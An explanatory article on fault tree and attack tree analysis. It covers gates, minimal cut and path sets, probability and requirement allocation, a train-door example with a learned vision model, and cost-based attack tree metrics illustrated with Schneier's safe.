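# Fault Trees and Attack Trees for Systems with Learned Components

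## What are fault trees and attack trees?

A fault tree is a diagram that breaks an unwanted event in a system into its causes. The event is at the top, with the conditions that could cause it below, then the causes of those conditions, and so on until the analyst sees no need to explain further. An attack tree has the same form, but its root is an attacker's goal and its leaves are the steps an attacker might take. Safety engineers have drawn fault trees since the early 1960s, for missiles, aircraft and nuclear power stations. Security engineers adopted the idea in the 1990s. Both work backwards from the unwanted outcome to find the causes that the design has to prevent.

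The event at the root is the top event. It is often a hazard, meaning a system state that can lead to harm, such as gas collecting in a kitchen, but it can also be the harm itself, such as an explosion. The leaves are basic events, the causes that the analyst does not break down further. Which events are basic depends on who draws the tree. "The boiler valve sticks" may be a leaf in a tree for a whole house and the top event in the valve maker's tree. In *Fault Tree Handbook*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's manual on the method, Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) call the point where the analyst stops breaking down causes the "limit of resolution". They advise stopping at parts for which failure data exist if the tree is to yield a probability.

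The top event must also be chosen carefully, because the analysis becomes unmanageable if it is too general and misses most of the system if it is too specific. For the Minuteman, an American nuclear missile, analysts needed only three trees: one for an inadvertent programmed launch, one for accidental ignition of the motor and one for a launch caused by a fault. According to Vesely and colleagues, working through those three led the analysts to examine the entire system.

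### Gates

Between an event and its causes sits a gate, a symbol for how the causes combine.

Under an OR gate, any one of the causes is enough. For example, a lamp goes dark if the bulb burns out or the current stops. Under an AND gate, all of the causes must occur. You are locked out if you have lost your key and the neighbour who keeps the spare is away. Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety*, an early guide for aircraft designers, gives a test for choosing the gate. If the lower event would cause the higher one by itself, the analyst uses OR. Otherwise, the analyst works out what is necessary and sufficient to cause the higher event, and uses AND.

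A k-out-of-n gate lies between an AND gate and an OR gate. The event above it occurs if at least k of its n causes do. For example, a committee of five with a quorum of three cannot meet if any three members are absent. In general, a system that needs m of its n parts fails when n − m + 1 of them fail, so a cooling system that needs two of its three pumps fails when two pumps fail. The gate is shorthand, since an analyst could instead draw the pumps as three AND gates, one for each pair, under a single OR gate. The committee would need ten AND gates, and the analyst would probably omit one by mistake. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), NASA's update of the 1981 manual, gives this reason for using the gate, which it calls a COMBINATION gate.

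Another common gate is the INHIBIT gate, which is an AND gate with a single cause and a condition. For example, cold weather freezes a fuel line only if the temperature drops below the fuel's freezing point.

The inputs to an OR gate are more specific versions of the event above it, not strictly causes of it. For example, "the valve is closed because of a hardware failure" and "the valve is closed because someone forgot to reopen it" are both more specific ways of saying that the valve is closed. The inputs to an AND gate produce the output together. Vesely and colleagues use this difference to check a finished tree. If one event seems to cause another through an OR gate, the analyst has probably missed an AND gate with some further condition that must also hold.

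### Immediate, necessary and sufficient

The gates are easy to understand, but deciding what goes under them is hard. Vesely and colleagues give a rule for this that the rest of the method depends on. The analyst lists the immediate, necessary and sufficient causes of each event, then treats each cause as a small top event and repeats the process.

They demonstrate it on a system of five parts, which they suggest could be a circuit, a set of valves or a chain of command. In the chain of command, for example, a director gives an order to two managers. Either manager can pass it to a clerk, who sends it to the warehouse. The top event is that no order reaches the warehouse. We assume that no message gets lost on the way.

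It is tempting to write "the clerk received no order" as the cause. But that is two steps back. The immediate cause is that the clerk sent nothing, and this can happen in two ways: the order came and the clerk did not send it, or no order came. An analyst who jumps straight to the second loses the forgetful clerk from the tree for good. Taken one step at a time, the tree comes out like this:

- No order reaches the warehouse, because the clerk sends nothing (OR)
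  - The clerk receives the order and does not send it
  - The clerk receives no order (AND)
    - The first manager passes nothing on (OR)
      - The first manager receives the order and does not pass it on
      - The director gives no order
    - The second manager passes nothing on (OR)
      - The second manager receives the order and does not pass it on
      - The director gives no order

The director could have a branch too, split into failing to act and never hearing that an order was needed. Even without that branch, the tree shows that having two managers does not protect against the director's silence, because it appears under both. This is easy to overlook in the organisation chart. Engineers can find such weak points mechanically by reducing a tree to its minimal cut sets, the smallest sets of basic events that together cause the top event, or to its minimal path sets, the smallest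 sets of basic events that rule out the top event if all of them are prevented.

The word "immediate" is meant to keep the analyst from skipping a step. Stamatelatos and colleagues advise analysts to "think myopically" and give the example of a dry tap. The immediate causes are a blocked tap or no water reaching the tap. A burst main in the street may be the underlying cause, but it belongs several levels down the tree.

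"Necessary" and "sufficient" describe the list of causes as a whole. The event above the gate should occur exactly when the gate's condition is met. The lamp in the earlier example goes dark if the bulb burns out or the current stops. If the analyst adds "the lampshade cracks", the list contains an unnecessary cause. Since each leaf tends to become a requirement, somebody will specify a stronger lampshade, which does nothing to keep the lamp lit. If the analyst instead leaves out the current, the list is no longer sufficient to account for the event. Nobody writes a requirement for the power supply, and the lamp can go dark for a reason that is not in the tree.

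Adding or omitting a cause has different consequences under an AND gate. Suppose a hospital ward goes dark if the mains fail and the backup generator fails to start. If the analyst adds an irrelevant third input, such as "the night porter's torch is flat", the tree implies that fresh torch batteries are enough to keep the ward lit. This is worse than wasting money, because engineers may rely on the batteries to prevent a blackout. Leaving out the generator is less serious. The tree then shows a mains failure as enough to darken the ward, and the hospital pays for a more reliable supply than it needs.

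Sufficiency is easy to overlook. *Fault Tree Analysis* (Ericson, 2000), a safety engineer's tutorial, explains "sufficient" as not including more than the minimum necessary, which only restates "necessary". The list of causes must also leave none out. Omissions are much harder to check for than unnecessary causes, because nothing in the tree shows that a cause is missing.

Each event in a fault tree should state both what goes wrong and when, as in "motor fails to start when power is applied" rather than just "motor failure". If a part would pass a fault on by working normally, analysts must assume that it works normally, and not count on a lucky failure to stop the fault. Vesely and colleagues call this the No Miracles Rule.

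### Where the methods came from

H. Watson of Bell Telephone Laboratories, working with A. Mearns, devised fault trees for the US Air Force to evaluate the Minuteman launch control system. Ericson gives the usual date of about 1961, while Boeing gives 1962. In 1963, David Haasl of Boeing recognized that the method could be used more widely. Boeing then applied it to the whole missile and, from about 1966, to commercial aircraft.

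According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, NASA avoided numerical risk analysis until after it lost the shuttle Challenger in 1986. Early in the Apollo programme, someone had calculated the probability of getting astronauts to the Moon and safely back, and the unacceptably low result put the agency off such analysis.

The nuclear industry gave the method its lasting form. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 *Reactor Safety Study* combined fault trees with event trees (diagrams that run forward from a first failure to its possible outcomes) to estimate the risk of accidents at American nuclear plants. A group that reviewed the study recommended that the Commission use both kinds of tree more widely. The *Fault Tree Handbook* of 1981 was part of the response, and grew out of a course taught to more than 200 of the Commission's staff and contractors. Fault trees now have an international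 standard, IEC 61025, and IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* lists aviation software and nuclear instrumentation among the fields whose safety frameworks require them.

Security researchers borrowed the idea of attack trees from fault trees. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, 2013), a survey of more than thirty such diagram methods, traces attack trees back to the "threat logic trees" that Weiss introduced in 1991. Weiss's example clearly resembles a fault tree, and its root is an intruder gaining administrator privileges on a Unix computer. The survey credits the name "attack tree" to Salter, Saydjari and colleagues (1998), in *Toward a Secure System Engineering Methodology*, although a patent that the cryptographer Bruce Schneier filed in December 1996 also uses it.

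*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999), a magazine article, made the method popular. The root of its example tree is opening a safe. An attacker can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or arrange for the installers to fit it badly. These four options are joined by an OR. Eavesdropping, one way to learn the combination, needs an AND because the attacker must both listen and get the owner to say the numbers aloud. The leaves can also carry values, such as what each step would cost the attacker.

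### Parts that nobody designed in writing

A failure mode is a way a component's behaviour can depart from what its designers require. A doorbell has three: it can stay silent when someone presses the button, ring when nobody has pressed it, or keep ringing after they let go. To find the causes, an analyst checks the circuit diagram for the doorbell's parts, which are a switch, a battery, some wire and a bell with an electromagnet. Each part has its own failure modes. For example, the switch can fail to make contact, fail to break contact, or close by accident.

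Vesely and colleagues turn this into a routine in which the analyst puts an OR gate under each component fault and looks for three kinds of cause. In a primary fault, the component fails in conditions it was built for, as when a pressure tank with a bad weld bursts below its rated pressure. In a secondary fault, it fails in conditions that exceed what it was built for. In a command fault, the component works properly but at the wrong time or place, usually because something upstream sent it a wrong signal. The routine assumes that someone has written down what the component should do, how it does it and in what conditions.

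A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data, not from a written design. One example is software that detects pedestrians in images from a car's camera. Its engineers collect many labelled pictures, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model until its answers mostly match the labels. The engineers know how they trained the model and what its output should mean, so they can name its broadest failure modes, which are missing a pedestrian and reporting one who is not there. But a tree needs its leaves named, and engineers usually find those names in a design diagram. No diagram shows the circumstances that will make this model fail, because nobody wrote the rule by which it tells a pedestrian from a lamp post.

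This is partly an old problem. Vesely and colleagues say that the faults in a tree are not exhaustive and cover only those the analyst judges most credible, and Schneier concedes that there is always a chance of having forgotten an attack. Engineers can also group less common faults together. In one of the *Handbook*'s examples, an amplifier can fail in 30 ways, two of which account for 95% of failures. The analysts group the other 28 and assume the worst about all of them. This is reasonable because they know from experience with that type of amplifier that those 28 cause only 5% of failures. With a trained model, it is far from obvious that the remaining ways to fail account for only a small share of failures.

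The same *Handbook* uses an example to show how ignoring events can make a system look safer than it is. Suppose the events in a tree each have a probability of about one in a thousand, and the analyst has ignored others with a probability of about one in ten thousand. If engineers then duplicate the parts in the tree, and the duplicates fail independently, the calculated probability of failure drops to about one in a million. The ignored events still have a probability of about one in ten thousand, so the system is about a hundred times more likely to fail than calculated.

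## How does a fault tree become a list of requirements?

An engineer gets a top event by negating a requirement for the whole system. If the doors of a driverless train must never trap a passenger, the top event is "the doors trap a passenger". The engineer works down to the basic events and finds which combinations of them cause the top event. Finally, the engineer writes requirements for the parts so that those combinations cannot occur or occur rarely enough.

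Christian Kästner, who researches software engineering, uses the train doors as an example in *Planning for Mistakes*, a chapter of his textbook on software with machine-learned parts. A camera films the doorway, and a trained model decides from the images whether anyone is standing in it. The door also has a pressure sensor. An operator can override both. With a letter for each basic event, the tree looks like this:

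- The doors trap a passenger (OR)
  - Both safety systems miss the passenger (AND)
    - The vision system misses the passenger (OR)
      - M: the model does not recognise the passenger
      - C: the camera is defective
      - L: the lighting near the door is too poor
    - The pressure system misses the passenger (OR)
      - S: the sensor malfunctions
      - W: the software that reads the sensor crashes
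  - O: an operator overrides the safety systems

Kästner advises engineers to describe the top event as something that goes wrong in the world, and to treat a model's wrong prediction as a leaf, one possible contribution to that event. A wrong prediction doesn't always cause harm. If the model overlooks a passenger, for example, the pressure sensor can still stop the door before anyone gets hurt.

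The leaves also differ in kind. A crash violates the software's specification. Poor lighting and careless use of the override violate no specification, but the designers assumed that the camera would have enough light and that operators would be careful. An engineer who looks only for faulty parts will miss both, so Kästner recommends reviewing the assumptions about the surroundings as well as the specifications.

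Kästner's fault tree also includes the event that a person is in the doorway. It is simpler to take this as given, since it would appear in every combination and engineers can't prevent it.

### Finding the minimal cut sets

An analyst can find the combinations by hand. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (Jahanian, 2025) describes a method that starts with the top event and keeps replacing each gate with its inputs. The inputs to an AND gate stay together in one row, because they must all occur. An OR gate splits its row into several, one for each input.

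For the train doors, the first step gives two rows, "vision fails and pressure sensing fails" and "override". Vision can fail in three ways, so the first row becomes three. Pressure sensing can fail in two ways, so each of those three becomes two. That leaves seven rows: {M, S}, {M, W}, {C, S}, {C, W}, {L, S}, {L, W} and {O}.

These are already the minimal cut sets, but often some rows are redundant. For the chain of command in the previous section, where either of two managers can pass the director's order to the clerk, expanding the gates gives these rows:

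- the clerk forgets
- both managers forget
- the first manager forgets and the director is silent
- the second manager forgets and the director is silent
- the director is silent

The two rows that combine a forgetful manager with a silent director are redundant, because the director's silence is enough by itself to cause the top event. Removing them leaves three minimal cut sets, two of which contain only one event each.

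Large trees have too many cut sets to calculate by hand. Vesely and colleagues mention one with 299 basic events, 324 gates and more than 64 million cut sets. Analysts in the 1970s coped by discarding the larger sets. The *Reactor Safety Study*, for example, kept only the cut sets with one or two events when it calculated the chance of independent failures. Many current programs convert the tree into a binary decision diagram, a chart of yes-or-no questions about the basic events, where every route ends in "fails" or "does not fail". *BDDs Strike Back* (Basgöze, Volk and colleagues, 2022) tested a program of this kind on 215 fault trees, the largest with more than 1,500 basic events.

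### Breaking every cut set

Analysts usually look first for cut sets with only one event, which Stamatelatos and colleagues call weak links. The train doors have one, the override. It is easy to see in such a small tree, but these events can be harder to spot when the system appears to have a backup. In an example from Vesely and colleagues, a pump fills a pressure tank. A pressure switch should stop the pump when the tank is full, and a timer should stop it after 60 seconds if the switch fails. Both act through the same relay, so if its contacts stick, the pump keeps running until the tank bursts, even if the switch and the timer work.

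Vesely and colleagues often set this tank as an exercise, and the most common mistake was to go straight from the burst tank to the pressure switch, leaving out the relay. They preferred to fix the design by removing the timer and fitting a relief valve to the tank. The valve responds to the pressure itself, so it still works when the relay has stuck.

An engineer can break a cut set with several events by preventing any one of them. Either a model that never misses anyone or a sensor that never malfunctions would break {M, S}. But the engineer has to break all seven cut sets, and it is easy to leave one intact. Suppose a railway abolishes the override and obtains a perfect model, a perfect camera and a perfect sensor. The doors can still trap someone if the lights go out and the sensor's software crashes, because the cut set {L, W} remains.

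To find the choices that leave no gap, the engineer negates the tree. The doors trap nobody if at least one of the two safety systems detects the passenger and no operator overrides them. In the negated tree every AND has become an OR, every OR has become an AND, and each event has become its own absence. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) gives the general rule: the minimal path sets of a tree are the minimal cut sets of the tree with its gates swapped. Expanding the swapped tree for the train doors gives two:

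- {O, M, C, L}: no override, and no failure of the model, the camera or the lighting
- {O, S, W}: no override, and no failure of the sensor or its software

Each path set contains at least one event from every cut set, so preventing all the events in a path set prevents the top event. The override is in both path sets because it is a cut set by itself. The number of path sets depends on how the cut sets overlap. *BFL* (2022), which presents a logic for asking questions about fault trees, includes a small tree that has two cut sets of two events each, with no event in common. That tree has four path sets, one for each way of picking one event from each cut set.

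Stamatelatos and colleagues suggest "minimal prevention sets" as a clearer name. Each one is a sufficient list of requirements, at least for the causes in the tree. From {O, S, W}, an engineer might write:

- The override cannot close a door while someone is in the doorway.
- The pressure sensor responds to any person whom the door touches.
- The software that reads the sensor keeps running whenever a door is closing.

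The model is not on this list, so if the railway could guarantee these three things, the doors would trap nobody even if the model missed every passenger. When a component's mistakes are hard to predict, the most useful thing a path set can show is how to prevent the hazard without relying on that component.

Putting "not" in front of a leaf rarely gives a programmer enough to work with. For example, "the software keeps running" does not specify how soon the door must reopen after the sensor registers something. *Linking Safety Analysis to Safety Requirements* (Hansen, 1996) addressed this for railway interlocking, the equipment that prevents signals and points from sending trains into each other's path. *From Safety Analysis to Formal Specification* (Hansen, Ravn and Stavridou, 1998) proposed the same approach for safety-critical software in general. They treat the fault tree as a set of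 logical formulas about how the system changes over time, and use the same model of the system for the tree and the program. The software requirements, including their timing, then follow from the formulas.

Breaking cut sets also relies on the tree being coherent, meaning that the failure of a part never makes the system safer. Jahanian gives an example where this is false. When a gas pipe leaks, an isolation valve should shut. If it stays open, a spark near the leak causes an explosion. If it shuts, pressure builds up behind it, and a relief valve must open or the pipe bursts next to a permanent source of ignition. The spark and the failure of the relief valve each have a probability of 0.05. A leak therefore leads to an explosion one time in 20 whether or not the isolation valve shuts, so requiring a more reliable isolation valve would not make an explosion less likely.

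### Adding probabilities

No railway can guarantee a perfect sensor, and this is the reason to have the model as well. Once the requirements are about how often a part may fail, the engineer needs numbers. The ones below are invented. Each is the probability that the event occurs on one occasion when the doors close on a person:

- M, the model: 0.001
- L, the lighting: 0.0001
- C, the camera: 0.00001
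- S, the sensor: 0.00001
- W, the sensor's software: 0.00001
- O, the override: 0.0000001

The probability of a cut set is the product of the probabilities of its events. For {M, S} it is 0.001 × 0.00001, or 10 in a billion. Adding the probabilities of all the cut sets gives the probability of the top event.

| Minimal cut set | Trapped passengers per billion closings on a person |
|---|---|
| {O} | 100 |
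| {M, S} | 10 |
| {M, W} | 10 |
| {L, S} | 1 |
| {L, W} | 1 |
| {C, S} | 0.1 |
| {C, W} | 0.1 |
| Total | 122.2 |

The total is about 1.2 in 10 million. If the doors close on somebody 100,000 times a year, they trap a passenger about once every 80 years.

The override accounts for 82% of the total, even though it is the least likely event in the tree, because it can cause the top event on its own. The two cut sets that include the model, the least reliable component, account for only 16%. An engineer who chose what to fix by reliability alone would therefore spend money on the model instead of the override.

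A single-event cut set is not always the largest contributor, though. Portinale and Bobbio (2013) analysed an industrial controller with three parallel channels and a voter that takes the majority of their outputs. Of its 59 minimal cut sets, only the voter's failure was a single event. After 400,000 hours of operation, the probability that the voter had failed was 2.6%. Each processor had a 17.5% chance of having failed by then, so the probability that any given pair had both failed was higher, at 3.1%.

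Another way to rank the parts is to assume that one has failed and see how much the total rises. Stamatelatos and colleagues list this among the standard measures of importance. If the model missed everyone, the doors would trap about 1 in 50,000 of the people they closed on, about 160 times the original rate. If the pressure sensor had failed, they would trap about 1 in 900, or 9,000 times the original rate. The sensor adds little to the original total only because it rarely fails, so the railway needs to know quickly when it does.

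This leads to a maintenance requirement, because a sensor failure that nobody notices lasts until the next test. Vesely and colleagues approximate the probability that such a part is out of action as half its failure rate multiplied by the time between tests. If the sensor fails once in a million hours, staff or an automatic check must test it every 20 hours to keep that probability at 0.00001. Testing it once a month instead raises the probability to 0.00036, and the total for the doors rises from 1.2 in 10 million to about 5 in 10 million.

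One of the calculation's two simplifications is to add the probabilities of the cut sets, which counts an occasion twice if two of them occur at once. Engineers call this the rare-event approximation, because such overlaps hardly matter when every cut set is unlikely. It can only make the total too high, and Vesely and colleagues put the error at less than about 10% as long as the total is below 0.1. For the train doors, the exact result differs by 0.002%.

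The other, more dangerous simplification is to treat the events as independent. Multiplying 0.001 by 0.00001 assumes that the sensor is no more likely to malfunction when the model has missed someone than at any other time. The second number should be the probability that the sensor fails given that the model has failed. This could be far higher than 0.00001, for instance if a small child is both hard for the model to recognise and too light to trigger the sensor. Portinale and Bobbio call the assumption of independence the major weak point of fault-tree analysis. Vesely and colleagues warn that if every cut set in a tree has two or more events, the true probability may be much higher than the calculated one. They would then use the result to compare designs, but would not rely on it to estimate how often the system will fail.

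### Dividing up a target

To set requirements, the engineer runs the calculation in reverse, from the top event to the parts. Stamatelatos and colleagues describe how a design team gives the top event a target probability and allocates it down the tree. Each part gets an allowed failure probability, which the team can pass on to the supplier as a performance requirement.

Suppose the railway's target is 1 trapped passenger for every 10 million times a door closes on someone. The design narrowly misses it, at 1.2 in 10 million. The allowances below an OR gate have to add up to the target, and the simplest split is an equal one. The override and the joint failure of the two safety systems each get 0.5 in 10 million.

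Operators must therefore misuse the override half as often as they do now. The safety systems are joined by an AND gate, so their two failure probabilities are multiplied, and the product can be at most 0.00000005. The pressure system fails with probability 0.00002, so the vision system can fail with probability at most 0.00000005 ÷ 0.00002 = 0.0025. The camera and the lighting account for 0.00011 of this, which leaves 0.00239 for the model, so it can miss at most about 2.4 people in 1,000.

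The override needs work. The model misses 1 in 1,000, so it already meets its requirement, provided tests can establish that rate for the people it will encounter in service.

The allowance of 2.4 in 1,000 is this high almost entirely because of the pressure sensor. If the pressure system failed twice as often, the model could miss only about 1.1 people in 1,000. With no pressure system, the vision system could fail at most once in 20 million closings. The camera alone fails 200 times as often as that, so even a perfect model would not meet the target.

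The equal split is also arbitrary. If the railway cannot reduce operators' misuse of the override below 0.9 times in 10 million, only 0.1 in 10 million is left for the safety systems. The model would then be allowed to miss only about 0.4 people in 1,000, a limit the present model does not meet. Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend trying several allocations to see which ones the parts can achieve.

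### Changing the design

If no allocation works, or if the cut sets show a weak point, the engineer changes the design. According to Kästner, most changes add an event to a cut set, so that more has to go wrong at the same time, while some remove an event. In his train door example, a second pressure sensor adds an event, and a fail-safe default that keeps the door from closing when the sensor's software stops responding removes one.

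In the table below, S1 and S2 are the two sensors. The last row adds the possibility that the override switches off the vision system but leaves the pressure system on.

| Design | Minimal cut sets | Trapped passengers per billion closings on a person |
|---|---|---|
| Original | {M, S}, {M, W}, {C, S}, {C, W}, {L, S}, {L, W}, {O} | 122.2 |
| Second pressure sensor | {M, S1, S2}, {M, W}, {C, S1, S2}, {C, W}, {L, S1, S2}, {L, W}, {O} | 111.1 |
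| Fail-safe default | {M, S}, {C, S}, {L, S}, {O} | 111.1 |
| Second sensor and fail-safe default | {M, S1, S2}, {C, S1, S2}, {L, S1, S2}, {O} | 100.0 |
| Override leaves pressure system on | {M, S}, {M, W}, {C, S}, {C, W}, {L, S}, {L, W}, {O, S}, {O, W} | 22.2 |

The second sensor enlarges three of the cut sets from two events to three. Both sensors depend on the same software, so the pressure system's failure rate falls only by half. The vision system may therefore fail twice as often, and with the equal split the model could now miss about 4.9 people in 1,000. The path set {O, S, W} becomes two, {O, S1, W} and {O, S2, W}, because one working sensor is enough. These figures again assume that failures are independent. Water in the door could disable both sensors at once. This would be a common-cause failure, in which one shared cause makes several components fail. Stamatelatos and colleagues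 treat a cut set made up of identical parts as a warning of such failures.

The fail-safe default removes the software crash from the tree, along with three cut sets. With these numbers it reduces the total by as much as the second sensor does, and it is probably cheaper. But it only covers software that stops responding. If the program keeps running and wrongly reports that nothing is touching the door, the door closes, and the tree has no leaf for that failure. The default also causes delays, since a crash now holds the train in the station. In a tree for "the train cannot depart", the same crash would be a cut set by itself.

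Neither change affects the override, so even both together only just reach the target of 100 per billion. Leaving the pressure system on during an override reduces the risk far more, even though it adds a cut set to the tree, because every way of trapping a passenger then includes a failure of the pressure system. The AND gate is now at the top of the tree. Vesely and colleagues recommend designing systems so that AND gates are as close to the top as possible, because this eliminates single-event cut sets. The drawback is that an operator could no longer close a door whose faulty sensor keeps reporting an obstruction, which may be why the railway wanted an override.

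When the design changes, the engineer has to redraw the tree and repeat the steps. The new override, for instance, needs a part that keeps the pressure system on while the vision system is off. That part can fail, and its failure together with an override is a cut set that the table does not include.

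## What changes when the causes are attacks?

The figures for the train doors assume that nobody is trying to trap a passenger. By chance, the lights fail and the sensor's software crashes together only about once in every billion times the doors close on a person. A saboteur who knows how to cause both failures can make them happen together on the first attempt. The set {L, W} is a minimal cut set in both cases, but the one-in-a-billion figure applies only to chance failures.

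### The logic carries over

*Attack Trees vs. Fault Trees* (Budde, Kolb and Stoelinga, 2021) compares the two kinds of tree formally. In their basic form, where the order of events doesn't matter, both are the same mathematical object, with leaves under AND and OR gates and a single root. The paper's example is a wooden gate. It breaks if the planks rot or the hinges rust, and the hinges rust if they are made of iron, the air is damp and enough time passes. An intruder can break it by cracking the planks or dislodging the hinges, and dislodging the hinges takes a fragile alloy, a crowbar and enough strength. Both trees have the form "a OR (b AND c AND d)".

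So an engineer can find minimal cut sets and path sets in an attack tree exactly as in a fault tree. Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg (2025), in *A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics*, describe an attacker who wants to get into an office:

- The attacker gets into the office (AND)
  - The attacker passes the turnstile (OR)
    - F: forge a badge
    - D: distract the guard and jump over
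  - The attacker gets through the door (OR)
    - F: forge a badge
    - S: follow an employee in

The minimal cut sets are {F} and {D, S}. Swapping the gates gives the path sets {F, D} and {F, S}. The building therefore needs badges that can't be forged, and either a guard who can't be distracted or a door that admits one person at a time.

The leaves, however, mean different things in the two kinds of tree. Engineers can estimate how often a fault occurs from records of similar parts. An attack step is the choice of a person who may have studied the defences first and can target the weakest part. Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg treat a fault tree as a special case of an attack tree in which the attacker is nature, but natural processes such as rust don't select their targets.

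The link between leaves and root can also be looser in an attack tree than in a fault tree. Mantel and Probst (2019), in *On the Meaning and Purpose of Attack Trees*, object that the formal definitions cover the attacker's actions and the gates but do not properly connect them to the goal. For example, a forged badge opens the door only if the badge reader accepts it. The fault-tree rule about immediate, necessary and sufficient causes is a useful check on this link too.

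### Cost, skill and probability

Fault-tree analysts mostly ask how likely the top event is. With an attack tree, the usual question is what the attacker's best option would be, and "best" can mean cheapest, fastest, easiest or most likely to work. In 2005, the computer scientists Mauw and Oostdijk showed how to answer all of these in the same way. The analyst gives each leaf a value and works up the tree, using one operation at OR gates and another at AND gates. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga (2022), in *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*, list the operations for the common measures:

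| Measure | OR gate | AND gate |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost | Minimum | Sum |
| Lowest skill needed | Minimum | Maximum |
| Shortest time, one step after another | Minimum | Sum |
| Shortest time, all steps at once | Minimum | Maximum |
| Highest probability of success | Maximum | Product |

At an OR gate the attacker takes the better option, while at an AND gate the attacker pays for every step but needs only enough skill for the hardest one. The method requires the AND operation to distribute over the OR operation. For cost, a crowbar plus the cheaper of two torches costs the same as the cheaper of the two crowbar-and-torch pairs, so the attacker can choose the torch without considering the crowbar.

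Fault trees and attack trees both use probability but calculate it differently at an OR gate, which makes it easy to get wrong. Budde and colleagues give a small tree whose value is 0.455 as a fault tree and 0.35 as an attack tree. One tree with these values has an OR gate over leaves of 0.5 and 0.3, and an AND gate that combines the OR gate's result with a leaf of 0.7. In a fault tree, at least one of the first two events occurs with probability 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.15 = 0.65, so the tree's value is 0.65 × 0.7 = 0.455. In an attack tree, the attacker picks the step with the better chance, so the value is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35.

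The lower figure assumes that the attacker tries only one of the two options. Kordy and colleagues report that Yager, who generalised the gates of attack trees in 2005, also considered an attacker who tries every option until one works. The fault-tree rule is right for that attacker. Yager thought such persistence unrealistic in most situations, but a program that guesses passwords can easily keep trying, so 0.35 understates the probability that such an attack succeeds.

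Fault trees and attack trees combine times differently at AND gates. Two machine parts wear during the same period, so the time until both have failed is the time until the later failure. A lone burglar who has to switch off an alarm and then quiet a dog needs the sum of the two times.

### When branches share a leaf

Working up from the leaves can give the wrong answer if a leaf appears in more than one branch. In the office example, distracting the guard costs $30, forging a badge costs $100, and following an employee in costs $80. The cheaper option is to distract the guard at the turnstile and to follow an employee through the door, for a total of $110. But a single forged badge opens both, so the cheapest attack costs $100. The error comes from minimizing the cost at each barrier separately.

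Counting a leaf twice is a dangerous error because it can make an attack look more expensive than it is, but never cheaper. An owner who wanted the office to withstand anyone with $105 to spend would wrongly conclude that it did. By contrast, the rare-event approximation for fault trees can only make a system look less safe than it is.

The right answer also depends on what the leaf means. If the turnstile and the door need different badges, the attacker has to pay for two forgeries, so $110 is correct and the analyst should draw two separate leaves. If one badge opens both, Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg get the right answer by passing more information up the tree. They keep the lowest cost of passing neither barrier ($0), only the turnstile ($30), only the door ($80) and both ($100), rather than one cost for each barrier. The AND gate at the top uses the cost of passing both.

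Counting the same leaf twice doesn't change the result for skill, because the larger of 5 and 5 is still 5. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues proved that the simple method gives the right answer for skill even when branches share leaves.

To find the cheapest attack, they convert the tree into a binary decision diagram, the chart of yes-or-no questions that fault-tree programs use. In the office example, the first question could be whether the attacker forges a badge. "Yes" adds $100 and leads straight to success. "No" means the attacker must distract the guard and follow an employee in, for $110. The cheapest attack is the cheapest route through the chart that ends in success. Each question comes up at most once on a route, so the cost of a step is never counted twice.

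The chart can grow exponentially with the number of leaves. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues proved that even finding the smallest successful attack is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every large tree. It helps to calculate separately any part of the tree that shares no leaves with the rest.

### Schneier's safe

Schneier applied the cost rules to the safe described earlier. If the attacker has no special equipment, the cheapest attack is to bribe the person who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner pays this person more, so that the bribe rises to $80,000, the cheapest attack costs $60,000, which Schneier presumes is the price of hiring thugs to threaten the person instead. The raise adds $60,000 to the bribe but only $40,000 to the cost of opening the safe.

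If the safe's contents are worth $100,000, Schneier suggests worrying only about attacks that cost less than that. This becomes a requirement that every minimal cut set cost more than the attacker is willing to spend. The safe does not meet this requirement yet, because threats and bribery each cost less than $100,000.

Suppose the owner now splits the combination between two employees. An attacker would have to threaten both, which the tree shows as an AND gate, at a total cost of $120,000. An attacker could also find a written copy of the whole combination for $70,000, so the owner has to destroy that too. The first two rows of the table below are Schneier's. The other two use these invented details and assume that every other route costs more than $120,000.

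| State of the safe | Cheapest attack | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Bribe the person who knows the combination | $20,000 |
| Higher pay | Threaten that person | $60,000 |
| Higher pay and split combination | Find the written copy | $70,000 |
| Higher pay, split combination and no written copy | Threaten both employees | $120,000 |

In a fault tree, making any cut set less likely lowers the total probability. A second pressure sensor lowered the total for the train doors even though the override accounted for most of it. In an attack tree, making any route but the cheapest more expensive does not change the result. Schneier's example is PGP, a program for encrypting email. Doubling the length of its key is pointless as long as an attacker can install a program that records what the user types.

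The requirement also needs to specify the attacker. The safe in the last row is secure against a thief who has no special equipment and will spend up to $100,000, but perhaps not against someone with cutting gear. Schneier points out that organised criminals may have large budgets and accept the risk of prison, while bored graduate students usually won't resort to bribery or blackmail.

A thief might also consider the chance of failure. *Efficient Semantics of Parallel and Serial Models of Attack Trees* (Jürgenson, 2010) calculates the attacker's expected profit as the probability of success times the gain, minus the costs and expected penalties. If the $60,000 threat works half the time, a thief can expect to gain $50,000 from the safe, for an overall loss of $10,000. A thief motivated by profit would leave the safe alone, even though the attack costs less than the contents are worth. By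 this measure, the cost requirement is stricter than necessary. The requirement gives no protection against someone who has the money and wants the contents for reasons other than profit.

In Jürgenson's first model, the attacker chooses all the steps in advance and attempts them in parallel. In the second, which he considers more realistic, the attacker takes one step at a time and decides after each whether to continue. For example, a thief tries a bribe first and hires thugs only if it fails. This saves money, so an attack that is unprofitable in the first model may be profitable in the second.

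An attack can do harm even if it fails. Thugs trying to force a combination out of an employee might injure the employee and leave without it. *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* (2023) therefore assigns damage to events throughout the tree and calculates how much damage an attacker can do with a given budget. A requirement derived only from the root would not cover the damage done by failed attacks.

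### Adding the defender

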